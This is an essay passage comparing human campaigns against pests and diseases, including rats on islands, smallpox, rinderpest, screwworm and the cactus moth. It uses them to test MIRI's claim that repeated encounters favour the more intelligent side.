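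A campaign to eradicate rats from Henderson Island, an uninhabited coral island of 43 square kilometres in the South Pacific, almost succeeded. In August 2011, helicopters spread bait containing the anticoagulant brodifacoum over the whole island, which had at least 50,000 Pacific rats. The campaign seemed to have worked until someone saw a rat in March 2012. Genetic tests indicated that fewer than 100 rats had survived and that no new ones had arrived. The survivors showed no resistance to the poison, so they had probably eaten little or no bait, perhaps because natural food was plentiful. The campaign had killed more than 99.8 percent of the rats, but within a few years there were tens of thousands again.

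Finding a few survivors is difficult even when the methods are good. Gormley, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative Decision Support for Eradication*, describe how a trap's chance of catching an animal falls with distance. If a trap at the centre of the animal's home range catches it with probability *g* each night, a trap at distance *d* catches it with probability

*g* × *e*^(−*d*²/2*σ*²),

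where *σ* measures how widely the animal roams. Suppose *g* is 5 percent and *σ* is 30 metres, so that a rat spends 95 percent of its time within about 74 metres of the centre. Over 30 nights, a trap at the centre has a 79 percent chance of catching the rat, but a trap 60 metres away has only an 18 percent chance. A team that does not know where the last rat lives has to cover the whole area closely enough that no home range lies between the traps.

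If the traps then catch nothing, the team still has to decide whether the rats have gone. Let *P* be the probability, before the search, that the eradication worked, and let *S* be the chance that the search would find a survivor if there were one. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the eradication worked becomes

*P* / (1 − *S*(1 − *P*)).

If managers are already 90 percent sure that no animals are left, finding none in a search that had a 53 percent chance of detecting a survivor makes them 95 percent sure. To become 99 percent sure, they need a search with a 91 percent chance. If they start at only 50 percent, even a search with a 90 percent chance leaves them about 91 percent sure.

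The formula works only if the managers have a realistic value for *S*. Gormley and colleagues warn that catches can fall to zero because the remaining animals avoid the traps, which looks the same as success. Managers therefore need another way to detect survivors, such as cameras or dogs trained to find droppings. The search can be very expensive. Bomford and O'Brien report that hunters on Raoul Island spent 1,000 days finding and removing the last goat, and that the last five goats cost $10,000 each.

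### Islands and mainlands

By about 2020, people had made around 1,550 recorded attempts to remove invasive vertebrates from islands, and about 88 percent had succeeded. An untried island may be harder than this figure suggests, because people tend to choose islands where they expect to succeed. Still, the methods clearly work on suitable islands. *Insights paper* (Norbury, Glen and colleagues, 2024), a review for New Zealand's Department of Conservation, describes how people removed Norway rats from Campbell Island in 2001 and ship rats, a related species, from the 12,800-hectare Macquarie Island in 2011.

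An even larger success came on South Georgia, a British island in the South Atlantic where Norway rats had arrived on sealing and whaling ships. Between 2011 and 2015, the South Georgia Heritage Trust, a charity, used helicopters to spread poison over more than 100,000 hectares in three stages. Glaciers that the rats could not cross divided the island into areas, so the team could clear one without rats returning from the next. Searchers with dogs later found no sign of rats, and the trust declared the island free of them in 2018. The glaciers were shrinking, and if the team had waited several decades, the rats might have been able to move between areas.

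Norbury and colleagues report that nobody has demonstrated the eradication of Norway rats on a mainland, except inside pest-proof fences. They give reinvasion as the main reason. But a determined government can sometimes defend a land border against rats. Norway rats reached the eastern edge of Alberta, in western Canada, in 1950, and the province has kept them from establishing a permanent population since. Inspectors check farms in a strip about 600 kilometres long and 30 kilometres wide along the border with Saskatchewan. Landowners must destroy any rats they find, and ordinary residents may not keep them as pets.

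Geography makes this much easier than in most places. Mountains protect Alberta's western side, and few people live along its northern and southern borders, so most rats come from the east. Rats on the Canadian prairie also need buildings or other human shelter to survive the winter, so inspectors know where to look. Rabbits crossing Western Australia could dig burrows almost anywhere, so the people who built a fence against them didn't have these advantages. Rats still get into Alberta, sometimes in vehicles, and in 2012 inspectors found a colony at a landfill in the city of Medicine Hat. Alberta has contained its rats, but it has to carry out inspections every year to keep them contained.

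New Zealand is attempting something harder with its Predator Free 2050 programme, which began in 2016 and aims to eradicate rats, possums, stoats and the stoat's relatives from the whole country by 2050. Norbury and colleagues concluded that current methods might eradicate possums but not rats or stoats. Island teams have relied on dropping the poison brodifacoum from the air, but rules restrict this on the mainland, where people and livestock live. Ship rats are not especially hard to kill, but they keep coming back. Stoats can travel 65 kilometres overland and swim five, and many of them, especially females, avoid traps. On Waiheke Island, near Auckland, stoats were still breeding four years into an intensive trapping campaign, with no sign that new ones were arriving from elsewhere.

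The Department of Conservation's current strategy for the programme, *Innovate for a predator-free New Zealand* (2026), adds feral cats to the list of targets and treats the years to 2030 mainly as a time to develop better methods. It distinguishes eradication, after which predators cannot return, from "elimination", which lasts only as long as people keep watching the boundary of a cleared area and catch any newcomers before they breed.

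The programme had met only two of its seven goals for 2025, according to the Department of Conservation's *Review of progress against the PF 2025 goals*. One of the missed goals was to clear predators from at least 20,000 hectares of the mainland and keep them out without fences. Early assessments indicated that a project in South Westland had managed this, but independent checks were still under way. The project aims to clear about 100,000 hectares and was more than 90 percent of the way there in October 2025, according to RNZ's *Birds and plants returning to West Coast, tour operators say* (2025).

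Towns have made progress too. In November 2023, the Predator Free Wellington project announced that it had removed rats, stoats and weasels from the Miramar Peninsula, a part of the capital with 20,000 residents (RNZ, *Rats, stoats, weasels eliminated from Wellington's Miramar Peninsula*, 2023). The project still uses more than 1,000 traps and bait stations to keep predators out of the suburbs it has cleared, according to Predator Free Wellington. The programme now aims to free one whole city of predators by 2030. In June 2026, the New Zealand Government's *$10m to accelerate predator free in Auckland Tāmaki Makaurau* (2026) announced funding for work that includes the first elimination project in mainland Auckland, the country's largest city.

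The small town of Russell, in the far north, shows how much effort it takes to remove rats. About 1,000 hectares of its peninsula are now free of them, according to the Department of Conservation's *Landowner support key to Predator Free Russell success* (2026). The local project has 7,500 traps and 10,500 bait stations across the peninsula, and about 98 percent of landowners support it. Rats still occasionally arrive by boat or swim across from nearby areas. Landowners can also withdraw permission at any time, and an untreated garden could shelter a new colony.

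Isolation and access were enough to let people eradicate rats from Campbell Island and South Georgia, which they have not been able to do in New York. The rats in all three places belong to the same species, and neither the rats nor the people were more intelligent in one place than in another. On the islands, the sea kept new rats out, and helicopters could spread poison almost everywhere because hardly anyone lived there. In New York, rats can move in from the next block, and many live on private property or underground.

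## Cases in which humans prevailed

Besides rats on isolated islands, people have beaten another fast-breeding opponent, the smallpox virus. In the 1950s about 50 million people caught smallpox every year. The severe form typically killed between 16 and 25 percent of unvaccinated patients (Khan, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia's Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977*). Nobody has caught smallpox naturally since October 1977.

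### Smallpox and the vaccination threshold

Epidemiologists use the symbol R₀ for the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody intervenes. It works like the growth factor λ, with one round of infection as the period. If vaccination protects a share *v* of the population, each case infects (1 − *v*)R₀ others. The disease dies out if that number is below 1, which means

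*v* > 1 − 1/R₀.

This is the same formula as the removal threshold for rabbits, except that vaccinators take away the virus's hosts instead of killing the virus.

*Extracting key information from historical data* (Nishiura, Brockmann and Eichner, 2008) gives the example of an R₀ of 6, for which the threshold is 83.3 percent. Most of the estimates it reviews lie between 3.5 and 6.9, so the true threshold was probably between 71 and 86 percent. Measles has an R₀ of roughly 12 to 18 and a threshold of 92 to 94 percent, which makes it much harder to eradicate.

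The estimates are easy to get wrong. An early analysis of a 1967 outbreak in Abakaliki, Nigeria, gave an R₀ of only 1.1, which implied that vaccinating one person in ten would be enough. That analysis did not account for the many residents who were already immune. A later one did, and gave an R₀ of 6.9.

The World Health Organization at first aimed to vaccinate 80 percent of the population wherever smallpox was established. India had reached that target in 1973 but still had 88,114 cases that year, as Pennington (2021) points out in *Herd immunity*. Transmission continued mostly where people lived close together.

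An average can also hide gaps. Suppose nine towns have each vaccinated 87 percent of their people and a tenth town of the same size has vaccinated 17 percent, for an average of 80 percent. With an R₀ of 6, a case in one of the first nine towns infects 0.8 others on average, so the outbreak fades, but a case in the tenth infects five.

Health workers therefore switched to ring vaccination, in which they searched for cases, isolated the patients, and vaccinated the people around them. This worked even where far fewer than 80 percent of people were vaccinated.

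The timing of transmission helps explain why. Nishiura and colleagues estimate that only 2.7 percent of infections occur before the patient has a fever, and another 21.1 percent in the first three days of fever, before the rash. If health workers isolated every patient just before the rash appeared, a case that would have infected six people would infect about 1.4. An outbreak could still grow, but the share of people who must be vaccinated to stop it would fall from 83 percent to 30 percent. The people most worth vaccinating were also easy to identify, because they were the patient's family and neighbours.

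The average smallpox patient took 12.5 days to fall ill after infection, so health workers had time to find contacts. Vaccination probably helped even after exposure. In Leicester in 1903–04, none of the 210 people vaccinated on the first day after exposure developed the disease, compared with 10 of the 116 vaccinated on the fourth day or later. Nobody recorded what happened to similar people who went unvaccinated, so these figures don't measure how many people the vaccine saved.

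Kretzschmar, van den Hof and colleagues (2004), in *Ring Vaccination and Smallpox Control*, found in a mathematical model that ring vaccination can contain an outbreak if doctors diagnose cases rapidly, but that even a successful campaign may take a long time. In the last smallpox campaign, in Somalia, the number of field staff rose from 381 in March 1977 to 3,301 in June. Anyone who reported the first case in an outbreak could earn 200 Somali shillings, and so could the health worker who verified it. The reward was less effective among nomads, who moved around too much. Khan and colleagues count 3,255 cases in these final outbreaks.

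*Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* lists the virus's main weaknesses: it infected only humans, it could not lie dormant in people who had recovered, and its symptoms were easy to recognise. A single dose of vaccine also gave long-lasting protection. If rats had carried smallpox, it could have returned to a village after everyone there had been vaccinated or had recovered. If it had hidden in the body as HIV does, isolating people with a rash would have missed many carriers.

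Smallpox also never evolved resistance to the vaccine. The virus copies its DNA fairly accurately, so it mutates slowly. The vaccine is a related live virus that trains the immune system to recognise many smallpox proteins at once, so a mutant with one altered protein would still have been vulnerable through the others.

### Rinderpest

Rinderpest, a relative of measles, killed cattle and buffalo. An outbreak that reached Britain in 1865 killed at least 420,000 cows. In 2011 two international organisations declared rinderpest eradicated, making it the second disease to be eradicated, after smallpox.

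Pennington attributes this to herd immunity, meaning that vaccinators protected enough animals to stop the virus spreading. One dose of their vaccine protected an animal for life against every variant, and a later version could last 30 days without refrigeration.

Herd immunity only partly explains the eradication of rinderpest. Vaccinating entire national herds worked in most countries but failed in others, including Ethiopia, Uganda and Sudan, where herders moved about and governments had little money. *A Novel Integrated and Labile eHealth System* describes how campaigns there abandoned blanket vaccination and concentrated on communities known to be infected. They eradicated the disease within a few years. As with smallpox, the campaigns succeeded despite low coverage elsewhere because they knew where the virus was.

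An earlier African campaign, JP15, controlled rinderpest but stopped short of eradicating it, and the disease came back as a major epidemic. *Strategies for the Global Eradication of Peste des Petits Ruminants*, on a related disease of sheep and goats, attributes this partly to the organisers' failure to win over cattle keepers. It also cites a warning that patchy vaccination can be worse than none, because it makes the disease harder to notice without stopping it.

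Unlike smallpox, rinderpest infected many wild species, including buffalo and wildebeest, but these animals do not seem to have sustained the virus for long without cattle. *Eradicating the Scourge of Peste Des Petits Ruminants from the World* lists the lack of an important wildlife reservoir among the advantages for eradication that smallpox and rinderpest shared. Recovered animals did not carry the rinderpest virus, and it did not survive long outside a host.

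### Prickly pear and the cactus moth

Settlers brought prickly pear, a group of American cacti, to Australia in the late 1780s, partly in the hope of producing red dye from the insects that feed on it. According to *Challenges Inherent in Controlling Prickly Pear Species*, it covered about 4 million hectares by 1900 and more than 24 million by 1925, which is about the area of the United Kingdom. The infested area had grown by roughly 7 percent a year, much more slowly than the rabbit population. But the usual methods of removal could spread the plants, because pieces took root when farmers ploughed or chopped them up. *Adapting to Climate Change with Opuntia* describes how many owners abandoned their land.

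In 1926, scientists introduced *Cactoblastis cactorum*, an Argentine moth whose caterpillars hollow out the cactus pads. People released about 2.2 billion eggs between 1927 and 1931, or around 90 per infested hectare. The moths then bred and found new plants on their own. Within several years, the caterpillars had destroyed most of the dense stands, and farmers returned to the land.

Prickly pear still grows in Australia, but the moths have kept it suppressed, with much less renewal than the rabbit viruses need. When the cactus becomes common again, the moths have more food and multiply. The plant also spreads largely from its own broken pieces, which are genetically identical to it, so natural selection has less variation to act on.

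The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut treats the moth as an exception to a poor record of using one reproducing organism to control another. The usual counterexample is the cane toad. In 1935 Australian officials imported about a hundred toads to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads do eat these beetles, but they climb badly, and the beetles live at the top of the cane. The toads spread across Queensland and beyond, poisoning native predators. The two projects began less than ten years apart in the same country and relied on the same general idea, but only the moth project's organisers had a good understanding of how their animal would behave outside the laboratory.

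The moth itself later became a problem. After people took it to the Caribbean island of Nevis in 1957, it turned up in Florida in 1989 and spread as far as Texas and North Carolina. *Reproductive Biology and Rearing Improvements of Apanteles opuntiarum* reports that in 2006 the moth reached two islands in Mexico, where prickly pear is a valuable crop, and that the government responded by removing host plants, setting traps and releasing sterile moths.

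### Screwworm and the sterile males

The release of sterile insects first succeeded on a large scale against the New World screwworm, a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. Its larvae eat the living flesh, and an untreated animal can die within two weeks. Researchers at the US Department of Agriculture saw that they could exploit the fly's mating habits. A female generally mates only once in her life, and if she mates with a sterile male, her eggs do not hatch. The department therefore bred flies in factories, sterilised them with radiation and dropped them from aircraft.

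Suppose a wild population has a million females and a million males, and would multiply by five each generation if left alone. A factory releases nine million sterile males per generation. Only one male in ten is now fertile, so a tenth of the females have young, and the next generation has 500,000 of each sex. The next nine million sterile males outnumber the wild ones 18 to one. The number of wild females falls to about 132,000, then to 9,500, then to 50, and the generation after that probably has none.

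Releasing sterile male flies becomes more effective as wild flies become rare, because the sterile males compete with fewer wild males and find the last females themselves. This makes the last flies much easier to eliminate than the last rabbits, since shooting becomes less productive as rabbits become rare.

However, the method fails completely if there are too few sterile flies. When λ is 5, at least 80 percent of matings must be sterile, which is the same as the removal threshold, so there must be at least four sterile males for each wild one. If there had been three million wild males at the start instead of one million, the population would have grown by a quarter in the first generation despite the same nine million sterile males, and faster in each later one.

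The Department of Agriculture declared the United States outside Texas free of screwworm in 1966, and Texas in 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026). In between, the country's confirmed cases jumped from 473 in 1971 to nearly 100,000 in 1972. The United States and its neighbours then drove the fly south through Mexico and Central America. They held it at the Darién Gap, a stretch of forest between Panama and Colombia, by continuously releasing sterile flies there. In recent years the American share of this work cost about $20 million a year.

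In 2023 the fly got past the barrier. Nobody has officially explained why. Cattle numbers in the Darién region had doubled since 2006, and the factory had trouble obtaining some supplies. Some researchers suspect that the factory flies had become worse at competing for mates after many generations in captivity. If so, selection had undermined the control effort by adapting the flies to life in a factory.

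People also had less capacity to respond than before. In the 1960s and 1970s, factories released 500 million sterile flies a week, but they closed after the threat passed. In KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*, the entomologist Dave Taylor blamed "somewhat overconfidence with the success of the program". When the fly returned, the one working factory, in Panama, produced about 100 million a week. The agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, said the country needed 400 to 500 million. A second factory has since opened in Mexico, and a larger one is under construction in Texas. By May 2026 her department had committed about $1 billion in emergency funds, equal to fifty years of spending on the barrier.

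The fly reached southern Mexico in late 2024 and a calf in Texas in June 2026. The United States had 48 cases by the end of August, only four of them from that month. By 6 November there were 116, up nearly 55 percent in about a week (Gibbs, 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*). By 4 December there were 218 in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Texas had 13, 24 and then 37 new cases in three successive weeks (Texas Business Brief, 2026, *Screwworm Outbreak Reaches New Weekly High in Texas*). A shortage of sterile flies is hampering the response (Davies, 2026, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*).

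Screwworm is still strong evidence of what people can do, since they kept a prolific fly out of most of a continent for decades. But the fly remained abundant in South America, and eradicating it farther north did not make the next generation there any easier to stop.

### Extinctions caused by humans

Humans have also driven many species extinct without intending to. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, around two thirds of the genera of land mammals heavier than 44 kilograms disappeared, including mammoths and giant ground sloths. Scientists still debate how much a changing climate contributed, but in Australia and the Americas the losses came after people arrived.

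In 2002, the ecologist Christopher Johnson compared the species that died out with those that survived and found that slow reproduction mattered more than size. Slow breeders were at high risk whether they were large or small. The slow breeders that survived tended to live in forests or trees, or to be active at night, and so would have met fewer people.

Very little hunting would have been enough to wipe out a slow-breeding animal. Suppose a population of 100,000 mammoths could grow by 5 percent a year, and hunters killed 6 percent each year. The population would shrink by about 1.3 percent a year. After ten years it would be only 12 percent smaller, a decline a hunter could easily miss, but after about 900 years there would be no mammoths left.

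North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century, but a female laid only one egg at a time. If each pair nested once a year and no birds died, two birds would become three, so λ was at most 1.5 and the removal threshold at most one third. The pigeons also nested in enormous colonies. Hunters learned of these by telegraph, came by railway, and killed millions of adults and chicks. The last known passenger pigeon died in a Cincinnati zoo in 1914.

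The bird's huge numbers gave it little protection. If the population grows by a factor of 1.5 each year before hunting (λ = 1.5) and hunters kill half the birds each year, three billion pigeons fall to a single bird in about 76 years. Three million would take 52 years, so starting with a thousand times as many birds adds only 24 years.

Rabbits breed faster when they become scarce, but passenger pigeons probably bred less successfully. The local hawks and foxes could eat all the eggs and chicks in a colony of fifty, but not in a colony of millions. Hunters may therefore not have needed to find the last survivors to wipe out the species.

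In *Multiple causes of high extinction risk in large mammal species* (2005), Marcel Cardillo and colleagues found that extinction risk among living mammals rises sharply above a body weight of about 3 kilograms. The risk for small species depends mainly on their surroundings, while for large species it also depends on traits such as slow breeding.

Large brains can make mammals more vulnerable to extinction. In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (2016), Alejandro González-Voyer and colleagues compared 474 species. Those with large brains for their size had longer pregnancies, weaned their young later and had smaller litters, all of which made them more vulnerable. The researchers found no direct benefit from larger brains to offset this. However, in a 2022 study of the ice age extinctions, Jacob Dembitzer and colleagues found that surviving species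 had brains about 53 percent larger than those of species that died out, after allowing for body size and type of animal. Large brains may have helped animals survive spear hunters and a changing climate, but not modern logging and firearms.

These findings affect the comparison with gorillas, which are among the most intelligent animals that people have endangered. Their intelligence comes with slow growth and few young, so their large brains may be part of the reason gorillas are easier for humans to overpower than rats are.

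Sourbut observes that most of the species Australia has lost died out as an unintended result of human activities, and often of the animals people brought with them, rather than from direct slaughter. Pigeon hunters likewise did not intend to wipe out the pigeons, and the loss put them out of business. Such extinctions show that humans can destroy other species, but even a long list of them is weak evidence that humans can make other species do what they want.

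### Do repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side?

In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied to Maciej Cegłowski's argument from emus. Its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* claims that "Repeated encounters favor the more intelligent and adaptive party". People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. If they didn't worry about side effects, they could probably engineer a disease to kill every rat. On this view, human dominance over other species is imperfect but grows quickly as people learn more, so a single defeat by emus means very little.

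The eradication of smallpox fits this argument well. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case came 181 years later, in 1977, after better vaccines, better organisation and failed campaigns. The virus, which could not learn, changed little in that time, while people kept what they had learned from each failure.

A footnote in MIRI's reply adds the example of a genetic modification that makes male mosquitoes father only sons, who inherit it and do the same, until there are too few females to sustain the population. This is one form of gene drive, a genetic system that passes itself to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring. An ordinary gene that starts in 1 percent of a population and has no effect on survival tends to stay near 1 percent. A perfect drive that does its carriers no harm passes to all their offspring, and the share of gene copies without the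 drive is squared each generation. That share falls from 99 percent to 98, 96 and 92, and is below 1 percent after nine generations.

Work on gene drives in malaria mosquitoes is a good example of people learning faster than an insect can adapt. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London used a gene drive to wipe out caged populations of one species within about a dozen generations. Earlier drives had failed because some mosquitoes had mutations at the site that the drive cuts, which stopped it from copying itself into their DNA. The drive harmed its carriers, so selection favoured these mutants. The Imperial team chose a site where almost any mutation makes a female infertile, so the mosquitoes had very few ways to become resistant.

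Gene drives have made much less progress outside the laboratory. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described gene drives against screwworm as experimental, with similar approaches under investigation for malaria mosquitoes and invasive rodents. A year earlier, the government of Burkina Faso had stopped the work of Target Malaria, a research project that hopes to use gene drives, days after the project released modified mosquitoes that did not carry a gene drive. Nearly ten years after MIRI's reply, malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year. Part of the reason is caution, as MIRI would expect, and not lack of ability, but inventing a technology does not give humans control if they can't agree to use it.

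People can also defeat a species and later lose control of it. By the early 1960s, campaigners had eradicated *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads yellow fever and dengue, from 18 countries in the Americas. Governments then relaxed their efforts, and the mosquito returned to nearly all 18. Screwworm also returned. People still knew how to make the sterile flies used against it, but they had closed most of the factories.

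Humans have had more success against rats on islands than in cities. People have attempted to eradicate rat populations at least 344 times and succeeded 318 times, according to Daniel Simberloff's foreword to *Eradications of vertebrate pests in Australia* by Gregory, Henderson and colleagues (2014). Teams have also moved on to larger and larger islands, as MIRI's argument predicts. City authorities have access to the same science, yet rat sightings rose in most of the cities researchers have tracked.

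Bacteria are the hardest case for MIRI because its phrase "more intelligent and adaptive" covers two qualities, and the more intelligent side may not be the more adaptive one. Doctors learn from each use of an antibiotic, but each use also selects for bacteria that survive it. People have stayed well ahead overall for the past eighty years, since most infections are still treatable, but some species have been getting harder to treat.

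MIRI's principle therefore needs a small change. Repeated encounters favour the side that improves more from one to the next and keeps its improvements. Humans were clearly that side against smallpox and prickly pear, but against bacteria it varies from drug to drug. The principle also doesn't specify how long the advantage takes to appear. People in Australia fought rabbits for most of a century before they released a virus that worked.

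### Comparing the cases

The table sets the cases side by side. Many of the entries are rough judgments, especially those on how united the controllers were.

| Case | Growth if unchecked | Numbers | Adapts to control? | Dispersal | Detectability | Reinvasion | Controllers' unity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbits, mainland Australia | About 3 times a year | Probably hundreds of millions | Yes, within 10 years | Fast | Poor when few remain | From neighbouring land | Mixed | Suppressed |
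| Bacteria | Up to 2 times in 20 minutes | Billions in one patient | Yes, within days | Between patients | Needs a test | Constant | Weak | Suppressed, with rising resistance |
| Emus, 1932 | Almost none in five weeks | 20,000 | No, but they scattered | Fast | Good | From inland | Weak | Not controlled |
| Rats in cities | Several times a year | Large, uncertain | Yes, over years | Short trips, or in vehicles | Poor | Constant | Patchy | Mostly not controlled |
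| Rats on islands | Several times a year | Often thousands | Rarely in one campaign | Blocked by sea | Poor when few remain | Rare | Strong | Usually eradicated |
| Malaria mosquitoes | Many times a year | Very large | Yes, to insecticides | Moderate | Poor | Constant | Mixed | Suppressed in places |
| Smallpox | About 3.5–7 new cases per case | 50 million cases a year | No | With travellers | Very good | Until every country was clear | Strong by the end | Eradicated |
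| Rinderpest | A few new cases per case | Large herds at risk | No | With herds | Good | Until every country was clear | Weak, then strong | Eradicated |
| Prickly pear | About 1.07 times a year, by area | 24 million hectares | Little | Slow | Very good | From surviving plants | Strong | Suppressed |
| Screwworm, north of Panama | Several times a generation | Very large | Uncertain | Fast, with livestock | Fair | From South America | Strong, then relaxed | Eradicated, but back since 2023 |
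| Passenger pigeon | At most 1.5 times a year | Billions | No | Fast | Very good | None | No plan | Extinct, unintentionally |
| Ice age megafauna | About 1.05 times a year for the slowest breeders | Unknown | Too slowly | Varied | Good for many | None | No plan | Mostly extinct |

Humans were far more intelligent than the opponent in every row, so the different outcomes must be due to other factors. But the deliberate eradications required inventions such as vaccines and sterile flies, which no other animal could have made.

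A high growth factor made control harder but did not decide the result. People beat smallpox and screwworm, which multiplied quickly, but failed against the emus, which hardly multiplied at all during the campaign. Large numbers did not decide it either, since people drove the abundant passenger pigeon to extinction.

The risk of reinvasion distinguishes the successes from the failures much better. Every lasting eradication took place on an island or covered the whole world, and screwworm came back through a gap in its barrier. Adaptation matters too, since none of the eradicated populations evolved a defence in time. The successful methods could also reach the last survivors, which the gunners at Campion had no way to do. Smallpox patients had a visible rash, sterile flies searched for mates, and helicopters could cover a whole island with bait.

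These patterns come from famous cases, which are not a random sample. People remember the Emu War because it is funny and the eradication of smallpox because it was a triumph. International campaigns to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria failed, and those against polio and Guinea worm are unfinished after decades. Including the campaigns against smallpox and rinderpest, two of these eight attempts have succeeded.

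Simberloff makes a similar complaint about research on pests. Writers who list the keys to successful eradication always have striking examples to support their lists, but the lists differ, and it is hard to know which to believe without statistics on all the attempts. Gregory and colleagues searched unpublished reports as well as the scientific literature and found 354 eradication attempts on Australian islands, more than double the number in a recent published estimate.

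## Cost, stakes and disagreement among the controllers

People may fail to control a pest because they have no method that works, or because they won't pay for one or can't agree to use it. A rough test is whether they would have succeeded with the methods of the time if they had been united and had spent whatever was needed. By that test, the Emu War was a failure of will, since Australia committed only three soldiers to it. So were the returns of screwworm and the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, because governments had cut back programmes that worked. The failures to control rabbits on the Australian mainland and drug-resistant bacteria were mainly failures of ability, since no amount of money would have bought a way to reach them all. City rats and malaria mosquitoes are mixed cases.

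Cost can make it hard to tell whether people were unable to control an animal or decided it was too expensive. *The Rabbit Calicivirus Disease (RCD) Saga* (1998), an official inquiry by New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, reports that on land that suits rabbits, keeping them down with poison, guns and fences often cost more than the farm could earn. A farmer who gave up there may simply have calculated that continuing would lose money.

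### The life–dinner principle

A rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, but a fox that loses only misses a meal. The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs called this the life–dinner principle in their 1979 paper *Arms races between and within species*. A mutation that makes rabbits slower soon disappears, because slow rabbits die before they breed. One that makes foxes slower can last longer, because a slow fox may raise some cubs before it starves. They argued that selection should therefore act more strongly on the rabbits and keep them ahead.

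This holds only if other things are equal. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, tested the principle mathematically and found that the numbers of predators and prey can easily reverse it. A fox hunts all its life, but if there are hundreds of rabbits for each fox, a given rabbit may rarely meet a fox. Dawkins called this the rare-enemy principle.

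The formulas in their first model reduce to a simple comparison. Let *p* be the chance that an attack succeeds, *R* the share of rabbit deaths that foxes cause, and *F* the share of fox deaths that come from catching too little. The strength of selection is then

*R*/*p* on the rabbits and *F*/*p* on the foxes.

If foxes cause 20 percent of rabbit deaths and hunger causes 40 percent of fox deaths, selection is twice as strong on the foxes, even though a rabbit that loses a chase still dies. McLean and colleagues also cite research on food webs in which predators' feeding traits typically evolve faster than their prey's defences.

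If a farmer replaces the fox, *R* is the share of pest deaths caused by control. Unless it kills every pest, harsher control therefore selects more strongly for the ability to escape it, as the myxoma virus did in rabbits. Farmers respond to rabbits by deciding each year how much to spend on control, not by evolving in the same way. A farmer who loses $5,000 a year to rabbits has no reason to spend $8,000 a year removing them, but the rabbits keep breeding whatever the farmer decides.

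High stakes don't save a population that has no way to respond to them. Passenger pigeons had everything to lose and still died out.

Controllers also have less at stake as they succeed. Rabbit control took a quarter of the budget of New Zealand's agriculture department in 1895, according to *Rabbit Nuisance legislation* in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia. A 1947 law required local rabbit boards to adopt a "killer policy", which put killing rabbits first, almost regardless of cost. By the 1970s rabbits were scarce in all but the driest districts. The government began withdrawing its funding in 1979, and farmers eventually had to pay the full cost. When rabbits increased again in the 1980s, the government, councils and landowners spent NZ$28 million on a control programme from 1989 to 1995. Te Ara's *Rabbits* describes the gains as short-lived, because numbers began to grow again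 after several dry seasons.

Spending a moderate amount on rabbit control can be worse value than spending a lot. Braysher, O'Brien and Bomford (1996), in *Towards "Best Practice" Vertebrate Pest Management In Australia*, point out that fewer than one rabbit per hectare can eat every seedling of some native plants. A landholder who cuts the number to two or three per hectare may therefore spend money without saving any of those seedlings.

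Governments do pay for control when the stakes stay clear. Western Australia spends about A$2.5 million a year to kill the thousand or so starlings that try to enter from the east, or about A$2,500 a bird. In *Principles Underpinning Best Practice Management of the Damage Due to Pests*, Braysher, Buckmaster and colleagues (2012) think this is probably worth the money because of the damage starlings could do to crops.

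### Antibiotics and the cost to everyone else

A farmer who leaves rabbits alone bears much of the resulting loss, while a person who takes an unnecessary antibiotic bears almost none of the loss from resistance.

Suppose 1,000 people have sore throats, most of them caused by viruses, which antibiotics do not affect. A course of antibiotics is worth $5 to each person, for the small chance that it helps. Each course also makes resistance slightly more common, which costs the group $20 in future illness, or two cents per person. Taking the drug therefore leaves a person $4.98 better off. But if all 1,000 take it, each gains $5 and loses $20, so everyone is $15 worse off than if nobody had.

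This is a collective-action problem, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that all of them would rather avoid. Everyone in the example understands the situation, and each person is better off taking the drug whatever the others do, so a smarter group with the same incentives would do the same.

The group can prevent unnecessary antibiotic use by changing the incentives. A charge of $20 a course would deter everyone in the example, but it would also deter poor patients with serious infections. Larger decision-makers have more reason to limit use because they bear more of the damage. If a hospital's own patients suffered 30 percent of the loss, each unnecessary course would cost them $6 and bring a benefit of only $5. A country that restricts antibiotics also gets only part of the benefit, because resistant bacteria cross borders.

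Pest control has the same difficulty. A farmer who clears a property of rabbits also protects the neighbours, who pay nothing. Braysher and colleagues warn that a district-wide programme becomes ineffective if several landholders refuse to cooperate.

### Conflicts over rabbits and poison

Some landholders refuse because they don't regard the animal as a pest. A feral pig can be worth A$100 to an Australian hunter who sells it for game meat. According to Braysher and colleagues, some banana growers in Queensland want the pigs gone when bananas fetch a high price, but welcome them when the price is low, because pigs eat fallen fruit that can spread disease.

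Rabbits once supported an industry in New Zealand. Exports of frozen carcasses rose from 25,000 in 1894 to 6.5 million in 1900, according to Te Ara's *Exporting rabbit skins*. The minister of lands, John McKenzie, remarked that the professional rabbiter would not kill the goose that laid the golden egg, and the arithmetic supports him. In the valley with grass for 1,000 rabbits, a trapper who kills them all has no income the next season. If he always leaves 500 alive, he can take another 500 every season, which is the largest catch the valley can sustain.

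The trade's defenders replied that nobody could exterminate rabbits anyway, so rural workers might as well earn a living from them (Peden, *Rabbits*, 2009). By 1943 even the chairman of the Rabbit Skin Committee was calling the trade "antagonistic to the killer policy" (Otago Daily Times, *War on the Rabbit*, 1943). The authorities deliberately wound the trade down, but it lasted until 1956.

In 1997 the conflict was between New Zealand farmers and their government. Ten regional councils and others had applied to import the virus that causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease, which was already killing rabbits in Australia. On 2 July the agriculture ministry refused. It had concluded that the virus would not threaten people or other species, but it doubted that the virus would work well and that the applicants could manage it. In late August the disease appeared near Cromwell, in the South Island.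 Whoever smuggled the virus in has not been identified.

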